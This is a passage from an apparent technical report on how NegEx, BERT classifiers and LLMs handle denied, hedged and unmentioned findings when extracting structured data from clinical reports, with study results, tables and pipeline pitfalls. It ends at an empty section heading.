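Specialists disagree on how to read "R/O". Weng and colleagues class "R/O pneumonia" as a suspicion that may point to disease. In the data of Lin and colleagues, two senior radiologists labelled "R/O metastasis in the anterior abdominal wall" as negative, although they were treating suspicious findings as positive. Both teams work in Taiwan, so the disagreement isn't simply a difference between countries. A model that follows one convention will score lower on data labelled under the other. Under the definitions used here, "R/O pneumonia" is uncertain unless the rest of the clinical report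 establishes whether pneumonia is present.

### How a language model's reading differs

An LLM breaks the text into short pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. It updates these numbers layer by layer using the other pieces, a process called attention. By the last layers, the numbers for "edema" can reflect the word "positive" in front of it, or a "no" twenty words earlier, without a list of cues or a word limit. The model has also learned from its training text that people treat infections that exist, so it has a good chance of interpreting both infection sentences correctly.

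An LLM's mistakes are harder to explain than those of NegEx. A reader can see why NegEx failed on "no cyanosis and positive edema" by counting the words. With an LLM, there is no rule to inspect, and a prompt that fixes one sentence may not fix the next.

Cheng and colleagues gave a small language model and a rule-based checker the same chest X-ray reports, along with scores from an image classifier, and used each to flag disagreements between the reports and the scores. The checker looked for cues within 50 characters of a finding. The language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained for the task, was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the checker.

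The rules did as well as the model when the classifier gave a high score to a finding that the report denied or didn't mention. They did worse than the model when the report affirmed the finding, getting only 69.5% of cases right when the classifier also indicated it. One likely reason is that a 50-character window often contains a "no" that applies to a neighbouring finding, though the team didn't count the causes of error.

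The size of the gap calls for caution, because the answers counted as correct came from another rule-based program, not from clinicians, and the language model had trained on that program's answers. Without that training, the same model scored 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### The i2b2 test

The best-known test of this skill comes from a 2010 competition organised by i2b2, an American research centre for health data, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Annotators had marked every medical problem in a set of hospital notes. For each problem, a system had to choose one of six labels: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional (such as breathlessness on stairs) and associated with someone else (such as a mother's heart attack). The test set has 12,592 problems, of which 8,622 are labelled present and 2,594 absent.

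Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) tested a range of systems on it in *Beyond Negation Detection*. The table shows scores out of 1 for four of them.

| System | Present | Absent | Possible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.962 |
| BioBERT classifier | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.901 |
| NegEx | – | 0.897 | – | 0.897 |

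At first sight, a general-purpose LLM is no better at recognizing denials than an algorithm from 2001, and a small model with some training does better than both. BioBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical text, does nearly as well as the fine-tuned Llama and needs far less computing power. It took 5 seconds per 100 problems on an ordinary processor, while Llama took almost 5 minutes on a graphics chip.

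But the comparison put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Everyone on the team works at John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software that competes with GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models had learned the annotators' conventions from the i2b2 training notes, whereas GPT-4o got only a description of the labels and one example. The competition's rules also forbid sending the notes to a cloud service, so the team replaced personal details and medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o, which may have made the text harder to interpret. NegEx had an easier test, because the team scored it only on problems that NegEx's search had matched, which left out 24% of the absent ones.

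GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

### Models of 2026

Weng and colleagues tested newer models on 1,200 of their radiology reports. They showed each model ten worked examples and asked it to delete every denial, along with any speculation that didn't suggest an abnormality. A program then checked which of twelve alert words, such as "fracture", remained in the text. The first column of figures gives the F1 score. The other two give recall for denials in ordinary phrasing and for shorthand denials such as "(–) Metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No".

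| Model | F1 | Recall, ordinary phrasing | Recall, telegraphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 4,200 labelled reports | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |

GPT-5.3 Chat scored within about one point of a model trained on thousands of reports from the same hospital and missed only about one ordinary denial in 80. Comparing its score of 0.974 with GPT-4o's 0.901 is risky because the texts and tasks differ, but plain English denials no longer seem to be much of a problem for a leading LLM.

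Some models still miss telegraphic denials. The open-weight Gemma 4 missed almost one in five. The prompt may be partly responsible, since a radiologist had refined it using GPT-5.3 Chat. In a small trial on about 80 reports, adjusting it for the other two models helped Qwen but hurt Gemma.

A high score in this study also doesn't guarantee the right status. The team grouped denials with findings that the radiologist couldn't assess, for example because the patient had moved. That works for an alert system, which shouldn't send an alert in either case, but in a table of fields it would turn uncertain findings into absent ones. Only nine of the test keywords were such cases, too few to affect the scores.

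### Denials in German

In German, "Kein Pleuraerguss" has the same structure as "No pleural effusion". But German writers can also put the "not" almost at the end of the sentence, as in "Ein Pneumothorax liegt auf der heutigen Aufnahme im Liegen nicht vor" ("There is no pneumothorax on today's supine film"). Seven words separate the finding from "nicht", which puts it beyond NegEx's limit. Researchers have translated the NegEx cues into German, French and Swedish, but translating the cues doesn't solve this word-order problem.

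German also combines a finding and its denial in one word. A patient who is "fieberfrei" has no fever, but a program that searches for "fieber" inside longer words will find a match and no separate word signaling the denial. English has a few words like this, such as "afebrile" and "nontumoral".

Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, tested models on emergency notes from a Stuttgart hospital. Mistral-Nemo, an LLM with 12 billion parameters that ran on the hospital's own servers, found only 16% of the negations, for an F1 of 0.25. A German BERT model that the team fine-tuned on annotated notes reached an F1 of 0.84.

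This is weak evidence about LLMs in general. Mistral-Nemo is a small model from 2024, and the test used 15% of 150 notes, or about 22. The models also had to mark each negation in the text, although these scores allowed some mismatch in the words marked. That is a different task from filling in a field, and a model could correctly record chest pain as absent but still fail to list the negation. In Passweg and colleagues' study of German radiology reports, the much larger gpt-oss:120b rarely reported a metastasis where there was none, so it can't have misread many denials as positive findings.

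Broader evidence is scarce. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) collects 87 tests of clinical language understanding in nine languages, but only four are in German, compared with 35 in English. Scores varied substantially between languages.

### What these tests can't detect

The i2b2 annotators could mark only problems that appear in the notes. In the invented chest X-ray report, they would mark the pleural effusion, the opacity and the pneumonia. They couldn't mark pneumothorax, because the radiologist never mentioned it. A model that labels the other three correctly gets a perfect score, even if it would also have recorded pneumothorax as absent.

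So a score of 0.975 on "absent" measures how well a model recognises denials that are in the text. It doesn't measure how often the model reports a denial that isn't there. The tests by Chapman and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues don't measure this either, since both start from words in the report. Lin and colleagues did score every finding in every report, but with only two values, so confusing unspecified findings with absent ones would not lower a model's score.

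This matters more for LLMs than it did for NegEx. NegEx starts from a finding mentioned in the text, so it can't give a status to one the text doesn't mention. An LLM usually starts from a list of fields and has to return a value for each, including those the report doesn't address.

### Several sentences, one field

A report may mention the same finding several times with different statuses, but the output table has room for only one, so the developer needs a rule for merging them. When sentences disagree, the labelling program of Cheng and colleagues ranks affirmation above uncertainty and uncertainty above denial. If the program finds none of these, it records the finding as not mentioned. The examples in this table are invented.

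| Sentences in the report | Merged status of consolidation |
|---|---|
| "No consolidation on the right. Consolidation at the left base." | present |
| "No consolidation on the right. Possible consolidation at the left base." | uncertain |
| "No consolidation on the right. No consolidation on the left." | absent |
| "Heart size normal." | unspecified |

The order makes sense when the sentences are about different parts of the body, because a patient with consolidation in one lung has consolidation. It fails when they are about different times. For example, it could mark an effusion as present in "The previous film showed an effusion. The effusion is no longer present." The team used only the findings and impression sections of each report, which excludes most of the patient's history. A developer who gives a model the whole report would need another rule to handle dates.

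When a sentence contains both a denial and an expression of uncertainty about a finding, the program records the finding as absent. That is right for "No effusion, as possibly seen on the earlier film", but wrong for "No definite effusion, though a small one is possible", where the radiologist has left the question open.

In the original NegEx, one denial overrode every other mention of the finding in the sentence. In one sentence, a patient "was placed under neutropenic precautions" (for a shortage of white blood cells) and two days later "was no longer neutropenic". NegEx marked both mentions as absent. Chapman and colleagues counted this as an error because the first mention should have been marked present.

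An LLM that fills in one value per field does this merging internally, and if the prompt gives no order of priority, the model has to choose one. Cheng and colleagues had an LLM label the same reports as their rule-based program, with a prompt that explained the statuses but not how to resolve conflicts between sentences. Even with denied and unmentioned findings counted as one category, the two labellers agreed on all nine findings in only 74.8% of reports, and in only 53.7% of those with at least one affirmed or uncertain finding. The team didn't break down the causes, so conflicting sentences may explain only some of the disagreement. A developer can avoid this problem by having the model list every mention with its own status and merging them in ordinary code, where anyone can read and change the rule.

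## What uncertain means, and how hedged findings are lost

A finding is uncertain if the writer mentions it but leaves open whether the patient has it, as in "possibly pneumonia".

Radiologists hedge some findings far more than others. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used 1,473 American chest X-ray reports in which annotators had marked each finding as definite or tentative. They marked 214 of 439 mentions of pneumonia as tentative, but only 11 of 908 mentions of pneumothorax. A radiologist can see the air of a pneumothorax on the film, but has to infer pneumonia from an opacity that could have other causes. Radiologists also hedge more when the image is poor. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' written reasoning about chest X-rays, 84% of the accounts of poor images contained a hedge, compared with 44% of the accounts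 of good ones. A system that drops hedges will therefore make more errors about pneumonia than about pneumothorax, and more on poor images than on good ones.

### Uncertain and its neighbours

Several other kinds of sentence mention a finding without stating that the patient has it now. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Sentence | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | "Opacity at the right base, possibly pneumonia." | pneumonia | uncertain |
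| Unspecified | "Heart size normal." | pneumonia | unspecified |
| Conditional | "Gets breathless when climbing stairs." | breathlessness on exertion | present |
| Hypothetical | "Come back if you develop a fever." | fever | unspecified |
| Historical | "Treated for pneumonia in 2019." | current pneumonia | unspecified |
| Belongs to a relative | "Mother had breast cancer." | breast cancer | unspecified |

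The hypothetical sentence is about the future, and nobody suspects a fever today. A doctor who orders a "CT to rule out pneumonia" does suspect pneumonia now. The conditional sentence contains no doubt, since the patient does get breathless, but only on stairs. A mother's breast cancer raises her daughter's risk but doesn't show whether the daughter has the disease. If the schema has fields for past illnesses and family history, the historical sentence and the one about the mother would each be recorded as "present" in the matching field.

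A borderline finding is also different from an uncertain one. A radiologist who writes "heart size borderline" may be sure that the size is near the limit of normal. The official American rules for coding diagnoses, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), state that borderline conditions are not uncertain diagnoses. The Munich chest X-ray schema has a single code for "ambiguous or borderline", so its users can't tell from the code whether a finding was uncertain or borderline.

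American hospitals already have to separate uncertain from unspecified in one part of their insurance claims. For most diagnoses, the coder records whether the patient already had the condition on admission. Besides yes and no, CMS and NCHS allow "W" if the doctor can't determine this clinically and "U" if the documentation is insufficient. The difference matters for follow-up because asking the doctor may turn a "U" into a yes or a no, while a "W" means the doctor has already said they can't tell.

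Rabaey and colleagues use "implicit uncertainty" for findings that the radiologist didn't mention, which this report calls unspecified. Their program infers some of these findings from others. If a report mentions heart failure but not the size of the heart, the program adds an enlarged heart, because their experts judged that more than 80% of such patients would have one. Rules like this added 4,761 findings to the 14,049 that annotators had taken from the text. The program therefore changes some unspecified findings to present or tentative, whereas the closed-world assumption would treat them as absent. It never infers anything from a denied finding, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply "no opacity".

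### The writer's doubt and the model's doubt

The word "possibly" can express a radiologist's uncertainty about a patient or a language model's uncertainty about its own answer. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) includes a chest X-ray report with "possibly mild degenerative changes in the thoracic spine". It also has a prompt for a language model to answer a question and rate its guess with a phrase such as "Possibly", from a list that runs from "Impossible" to "Definitely".

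A writer's uncertainty about a finding is different from a model's uncertainty about what the text says. "Possibly pneumonia" is easy to read, and its status is clearly "uncertain" because the writer was unsure. Checking the original report won't resolve that doubt, and only another test or a later note could. Suppose instead that a poor scan of a radiology report has blurred the word before "effusion", so that it could be "no" or "new". The radiologist knew which it was, and a person can find out by opening the original report.

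If a schema has a value called "uncertain" and the prompt doesn't define it, the model may use it both for findings the report hedges and for its own low confidence. Recording the model's confidence in a separate column is safer. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to mark body parts, definite findings, denied findings and uncertain findings in chest X-ray reports. Each copy also produced a confidence score. The software accepted a report if enough of the models' answers scored above a threshold, and sent the other reports to an expert. A report full of hedges can therefore be accepted if the models' confidence scores for them are high.

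The models were nevertheless worst at hedged findings. F1 was 0.96 for denied findings, 0.86 for definite ones and 0.75 for uncertain ones, of which the model missed almost a third. This may be partly because only 309 training sentences contained an uncertain finding, against 1,856 with a definite one. The 0.75 is a rough estimate, since the test had only 52 sentences with uncertain findings, but it is consistent with GPT-4o's similarly low score of 0.692 on "possible" findings in the i2b2 test.

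### From hedges to probabilities

A schema with a single "uncertain" value treats "most likely pneumonia" and "less likely pneumonia" as the same. Rabaey and colleagues tried to keep the difference by giving each hedged finding a probability between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had asked experts to rate phrases directly, but the experts' ratings varied too much. The team instead had language models compare phrases two at a time:

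1. Gemini, Google's model, extracted the hedge from each of 2,066 tentative findings. The team kept the 42 phrases that occurred at least ten times. The commonest was "or" (373 times), followed by "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
2. Four models compared every pair of phrases ten times, using different sentences from real reports with the finding masked. Each time, they chose the sentence that sounded more certain that the finding was present.
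3. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turned the 34,440 results into scores. Every phrase starts at 25 and gains points when it wins, with a larger gain for an unexpected win. "Less likely" finished last with 7.07 and "most likely" finished first with 43.44.
4. Each of the 2,066 findings then "played" against phrases with similar scores until its own rank settled. This step lets the rest of the sentence count, so that "probably pneumonia given patient history" can score higher than "probably pneumonia".
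5. Two radiologists read ten sentences with "less likely" and ten with "most likely". On average they put the chance that the finding was present at 0.17 and 0.84. The team fitted a curve through these two points.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (score − 24.89)))

A sentence with a score of 35 gets a probability of about 0.71, and one with a score of 15 gets about 0.29. The average across hedged findings was 0.46, so counting every hedge as "present" or every hedge as "absent" would discard a lot of information.

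Six doctors checked the ranking by comparing 50 pairs of phrases. They agreed with it on 66% to 86% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That supports the order of the phrases, but the probabilities have less support, because they measure how sure a radiologist sounds and nobody compared them with what the patients turned out to have. A rating of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that about 71 of 100 patients with that rating have the finding.

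The most common hedge on the list, "or", also conveys information that separate probabilities can't capture. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia or atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) may be confident that the patient has one of the two. A table with one field per finding lists both as uncertain and doesn't show that at least one is probably present.

### Why readers disagree about "cannot be excluded"

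Taken literally, "pneumonia cannot be excluded" is true of almost any chest X-ray, because an early pneumonia may not show. So readers have to guess why the radiologist wrote it. One may conclude that the radiologist saw something suspicious, and another that the radiologist saw little of concern and was being careful.

A study from a Bangkok hospital shows that both readings can be right. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) sorted 983 CT reports by their wording and then checked which patients had appendicitis. They counted "cannot be excluded", "possible" and "probable" as indeterminate.

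| Wording of the report | Patients | Had appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 54 (35.5%) |
| Positive | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

Two radiologists then reread the 152 indeterminate reports, without looking at the images, to work out what the original radiologist had meant. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71) and reclassified 33 of the reports as negative, including one in which the radiologist had written "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded" about an appendix of borderline size. Only one of the 33 patients (3%) had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the 119 (45%) whose reports stayed indeterminate. The two groups of reports used similar hedges, but the radiologists could separate them because they read the whole report, which a program that looks up phrases in a list can't do.

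Doctors also rank the phrases differently. da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to order ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.35. In both groups, ranks for "nonspecific" ran from 1 to 10. Some participants may have misread the scale, and a few such mistakes would exaggerate the ranges. At least one radiologist gave "compatible" a 1, although its median among radiologists was 10.

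The averages were much closer. "Probably" averaged 7.75 among the radiologists and 8.03 among the physicians. A scale built from many people's judgments can therefore be stable but still a poor guide to what one radiologist meant in one report.

### GPT-4o on limb X-rays in Aachen

The most thorough test of whether an LLM keeps these hedges is *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Aachen, Germany. In the study, GPT-4o read German reports on X-rays of the clavicle (collarbone), elbow and thumb. For each report, it filled in a template of 25 to 29 findings, such as fractures and joint wear, marking each as "true", "false" or "uncertain".

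The prompt listed typical hedges in English and German, including "nicht ausgeschlossen" ("cannot be ruled out") and "Verdacht auf" ("suspected"). It instructed the model to mark a finding "false" if the radiologist denied it or didn't mention it, so absent and unspecified findings got the same value. A medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, checked the model's answers for 1,371 reports from Aachen and 900 from Cologne.

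GPT-4o got 60,618 of 61,488 labels right, or 98.6%. The share of reports with every label right was lower, between 71% and 86% depending on the joint and the hospital. The results for uncertain findings were much worse:

| | Aachen: reports with an uncertain finding | Found by GPT-4o | Cologne: reports with an uncertain finding | Found by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clavicle | 9 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
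| Elbow | 78 | 48 | 49 | 26 |
| Thumb | 38 | 21 | 48 | 40 |
| Total | 125 | 71 | 113 | 76 |

Across both hospitals, GPT-4o detected uncertainty in 147 of the 238 reports that contained any and missed it in the other 91 (38%). These misses barely affect overall accuracy. One wrong label in each of the 91 reports would lower accuracy over 61,488 labels by 0.15 percentage points.

The prompt included common hedges, so a lack of instructions can't explain why the model missed them. It may have taken some of the stronger ones, such as "am ehesten" ("most likely"), for a diagnosis, as many doctors would. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't break down the misses by phrase or report whether the lost labels became "true" or "false". They also didn't report how often GPT-4o marked a firm statement as uncertain, so the study measures recall for uncertainty but not precision.

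Hedges were rarer in these reports than in those from earlier studies. The team suggests that radiologists may hedge more in countries where patients sue more often, such as the United States. If so, American reports would contain more hedges that the same model could drop.

The team then used the labels to train image classifiers, once with every "uncertain" changed to "true" and once with every "uncertain" changed to "false". The choice made no significant difference. For elbows, both versions had an average AUC of 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The team warns that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, because only about 0.5% of the training labels were uncertain. But that share was much larger for some findings. Counting uncertain elbow fractures as true raised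 the number of fractures in the training data from 379 to 505, yet the AUC for fractures was 0.87, compared with 0.88 when they were counted as false. The choice between "true" and "false" may therefore matter little for training this kind of classifier.

### When "maybe" becomes "yes"

The choice matters more when people use the extracted values directly. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports*, Pijanowski, Mezgueldi and colleagues (2026) studied lung cancer patients in Los Angeles after SBRT, which aims high doses of radiation at a tumour from several directions. They used Llama 3.3 70B to check 100 follow-up scan reports for two side effects, rib fractures and lung scarring, and for two kinds of cancer progression. Locoregional progression is growth at the treated site, elsewhere in the same lung or in nearby lymph nodes, and distant progression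 is growth anywhere else.

The side effect fields were yes-or-no, and only the progression fields allowed "maybe". The team scored the progression fields twice, counting every "maybe" first as "no" and then as "yes", in both the model's answers and the human reference standard. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Progression | "Maybe" counted as | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives | Missed cases |
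|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locoregional | no | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Locoregional | yes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 14 | 2 |
| Distant | no | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| Distant | yes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 6 | 0 |

For locoregional progression, counting "maybe" as "yes" raised the number of false positives from 1 to 14. In at least 13 of those 14, Llama answered "maybe" where the human graders answered "no". GPT-4o made the opposite error in Aachen, where it missed doubts that the radiologists had expressed. Radiation often leaves inflammation around the treated site, and radiologists describe it cautiously and recommend another scan. Llama tended to treat that caution as doubt about whether the cancer had progressed, even though the prompt listed such changes as benign.

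For distant progression, counting "maybe" as "yes" looks better because the model then missed no cases, but there were only four cases under one rule and eight under the other. Pijanowski and colleagues conclude that the rule should depend on the intended use. A clinic that wants to call back every patient whose cancer may have spread would accept some false alarms, but a researcher counting relapses might not.

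The graders also needed a rule for which hedges counted as "maybe", and other groups have used different rules. The table translates four sets of rules into the statuses used here. A dash means the phrase isn't listed in that set.

| Phrase | Kreutzer and colleagues | Pijanowski and colleagues | Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues | CMS and NCHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" or "possibly" | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
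| "cannot be excluded" | uncertain | uncertain or present | uncertain | – |
| "probable" or "probably" | – | present | uncertain | uncertain |
| "likely" or "most likely" | uncertain | present | present | uncertain |
| "consistent with" | – | present | present | uncertain |

All four agree only on "possible". Some of the low scores for uncertain findings may therefore reflect different conventions, as with "R/O pneumonia". Different conventions can't explain the Aachen misses on phrases that the prompt listed.

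The extraction results from Aachen, Los Angeles, and Shetty and colleagues are all for models released in 2024. Newer models may detect more hedges, but they will still need instructions on which convention to follow.

### "Probable pneumonia" in American diagnosis codes

In American billing, the correct way to code a hedged diagnosis depends on where the patient received care. Hospitals and clinics report diagnoses to insurers as ICD-10-CM codes, under rules that CMS and NCHS last updated in October 2026. For example, a doctor's final diagnosis for a patient with a cough and a fever might be "probable pneumonia".

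| Setting | What the coder reports |
|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient, at discharge | pneumonia, as if the doctor had confirmed it |
| Outpatient visit | cough and fever, but not pneumonia |

CMS and NCHS justify the inpatient rule by the care patients receive. The tests and initial treatment for a probable pneumonia are much like those for a confirmed one, so the pneumonia code describes the hospital's work fairly well. For outpatients, they point out that a diagnosis may take two or more visits to confirm. If pneumonia were coded at the first visit and ruled out at the next, it could remain on the patient's record.

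The inpatient rule applies to the diagnosis at discharge, so a suspicion that tests have ruled out by then doesn't count. It also requires a diagnosis from the doctor responsible for the patient. "Possibly pneumonia" in a radiologist's report isn't enough, because inpatient coders can't report an abnormal X-ray finding unless that doctor indicates that it matters. If the final diagnosis is "either pneumonia or heart failure", the coder reports both as if the doctor had confirmed them. A researcher who sees a pneumonia code in hospital data can't tell from the code whether the doctor was sure.

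An LLM that turns "probable pneumonia" into "present" would give the right code for an inpatient and the wrong one for an outpatient, and turning it into "absent" would do the reverse. If the model returns "uncertain" along with the original phrase, ordinary software can apply the inpatient or outpatient rule. The software would also need to handle exceptions such as HIV, which coders may report only when it is confirmed, even for inpatients. The doctor's statement that the patient is HIV positive is enough confirmation.

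## How an unspecified finding becomes absent in an LLM pipeline

The invented chest X-ray report contains nothing about pneumothorax, so the right value for that field is "unspecified", but it can still end up in the database as "absent". The schema, the output format, the prompt, the model's interpretation of the report and the clean-up code can each cause this change, and the database row looks the same in every case. A developer can confirm some of these causes by reading the code, but others depend on what happens inside the model, and there is less evidence for those.

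### A schema with no value for silence

If a report doesn't mention pneumothorax and the developer allows only "yes" and "no", the model has no correct answer, even if it reads the report perfectly. Answering "yes" would invent a disease, so the model will usually return "no". The list of permitted values is enough to establish this cause without an experiment. The Aachen template, which had no "not mentioned" value, worked this way, as do the device fields in the Munich schema.

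The reference standard can also record unspecified findings as absent. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read the notes of 329 outpatients at a Brazilian university hospital and coded 14 variables in each of two clinics, such as seizures or heart failure, as present or absent. They coded a variable as absent if the notes didn't mention it, so a model got credit for answering "absent" about seizures that no doctor had mentioned. The team acknowledges that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" but describes the rule as a common practical choice. The best of the five models tested, Qwen-32B, averaged about 0.9 in both clinics on balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. That score can't show whether the model could distinguish findings that doctors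 had documented as absent from findings they hadn't mentioned.

### A format that demands an answer

A developer can also mark a field as required. If the prompt only asks for JSON, the model can still skip the field or write null. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction with large schemas, points out that constrained decoding removes that option, because the software enforces the whole schema at every step. If the pneumothorax field is required and its only values are "present" and "absent", the model has to write one of them.

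Some prompts specify which value a model should write when it can't extract a required field. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests models that turn images into structured data. Under its prompt, the model should return the first permitted value on the list unless the schema supplies a default. It may return null only if the schema explicitly allows it. Under that rule, pneumothorax would be recorded as "absent" or "present" depending on which the developer had listed first.

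The best evidence that the format itself causes invented answers comes from outside medicine. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with reply counts but no reply text, then asked them to describe how people had reacted, which the models could not know from this information. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a JSON form with an "insufficient evidence" value, and in a form with required fields and no such value. The table shows how often five of the models invented a reaction.

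| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose, but it invented one in all 40 trials when the form allowed no other answer. Opus did better in the last column mainly because it broke the required format in 39 of 53 trials, which a hospital's software would register as a crash.

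Usman also tested support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model used it to explain that no quotation was available. A status field also uses a fixed list, so the model can't write such an explanation there.

Adding an "unspecified" value to the schema may not be enough for a small model. All nine open-weight models in the study, the largest with 26 billion parameters, still invented reactions at least 60% of the time when they could have answered "insufficient evidence". A prompt can't always make up for a schema that lacks such a value, either. With that schema, an instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested with it, though with only ten trials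 each.

These percentages come from a task about opinions, so they won't carry over to chest X-ray reports. But "absent" is an easy guess for a model filling in a pneumothorax field, because most patients don't have one. If the field is required and the report doesn't mention pneumothorax, a model seems likely to answer "absent" at least as readily as it invented opinions.

### A prompt that doesn't define silence

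If the schema allows true, false or null for pneumothorax and the prompt doesn't explain these values, "false" could mean that the radiologist denied a pneumothorax, or just that the report doesn't describe one. Both uses are common, so the model could apply either.

Sivaraman and colleagues had a related problem while building their extraction tool. For one research team, the model returned findings from passages that contained no evidence for them, until the developers told it to output nothing in such cases. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, the plan for a London study of prostate scans, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tell the model that an unmentioned item is null, not false.

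Models can still confuse "no" with "not documented" when the prompt tells them that silence does not mean "no". In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and the smaller gpt-5.4-nano to read American discharge summaries. The models filled in 17 fields, such as kidney injury or living alone, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote three prompts in different styles, all of which included the rule about silence. The smaller model read 6,500 summaries with each prompt. When its answers differed between prompts, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The model was fairly consistent about whether a finding was present, but much less consistent about whether the summary denied it or didn't mention it.

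Differences between the prompts explain some of this. One field asks about long-term cognitive impairment, such as dementia. For a patient with temporary confusion and no underlying dementia, one prompt required "no", while another accepted either "no" or "not documented". Prompts that differ on this point can produce different answers even if the model reads the summary perfectly. Murin also didn't test a prompt without the rule about silence. It is reasonable to infer that omitting the rule causes some errors, but the study can't show how large the effect is.

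### Completing the usual pattern

Radiologists often deny two findings in one stock phrase, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax". A language model learns such patterns from its training text. After reading "No pleural effusion" in the invented report, it might add the denial of pneumothorax itself. This popular explanation is plausible but still conjecture.

The most suggestive example comes from *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026), a diagnostic program that runs Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The program has the model rewrite each case as a list of symptoms that the patient has or denies. One patient was a 64-year-old woman with breathlessness and swollen lymph nodes, who turned out to have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model listed seven denied symptoms, but in the original text she denied only palpitations. The other six were chest pain, cough, fever, coughing up blood, night sweats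 and weight loss. A doctor would normally ask such a patient about all of them, so the model appears to have filled in the answers to a standard set of questions.

It is only one case, and Singh chose it to show how a user can correct the program. The output format may also have contributed, because a section for denied symptoms encourages the model to list some.

In Murin, one of the three prompts, written as a questionnaire, produced "no" where the others produced "not documented" on several fields, including cognitive impairment. An automated procedure had gpt-5.4 revise that prompt using examples of the disagreements. The final version instructs the model not to answer "no" just because the hospital stay looks uncomplicated, the discharge is routine or the patient is going home. Disagreements on the targeted fields fell from 547 to 75. The model may have been treating an ordinary-looking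 stay as evidence that nothing else was wrong. But the study compared prompts only with each other, so the new instruction could have changed the answers even if this was not the cause.

A model may also have trouble recognising that a report doesn't mention a finding. It can return "absent" for pleural effusion after finding one phrase, but to return "unspecified" for pneumothorax it has to establish that nothing in the report bears on the question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. Most of them could verify what a note contained but did little better than chance at noticing what it left out. The paper suggests this is because an omission leaves no text to point to. These results support the idea only loosely, since checking a note for omissions is a different task from filling in a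 field.

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could take reports that mention neither pneumothorax nor some finding that radiologists rarely record as absent, and ask the model about both. If the model is completing a pattern, it should return a false "absent" more often for pneumothorax. If it just has trouble recognising that a report doesn't mention a finding, it should make this error about equally often for both.

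### Clean-up code that merges blanks

Even if the model returns the right value, the program that tidies its output can still change it. Suppose the model writes 1 for present, 0 for absent and null for unspecified. A developer who wants readable labels might add this line of Python:

```
status = "present" if value else "absent"
```

Python treats 0, null and an empty string alike in such a test, so the line records all three as "absent". The invented report's pneumothorax field would change from null to "absent", even though the model had made no mistake. As with a yes-or-no schema, the code alone proves the cause. In the endometriosis study by Li and colleagues, the clean-up step could make the opposite error, turning a genuine "not detected" into "missing".

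Matching a finding to a standard vocabulary can reverse its status. Singh found 26 cases in which the software had matched a denied symptom to a term for a symptom the patient has. In one, it matched a denial of coughing up blood to the term for coughing up blood.

### Lost denials and invented values

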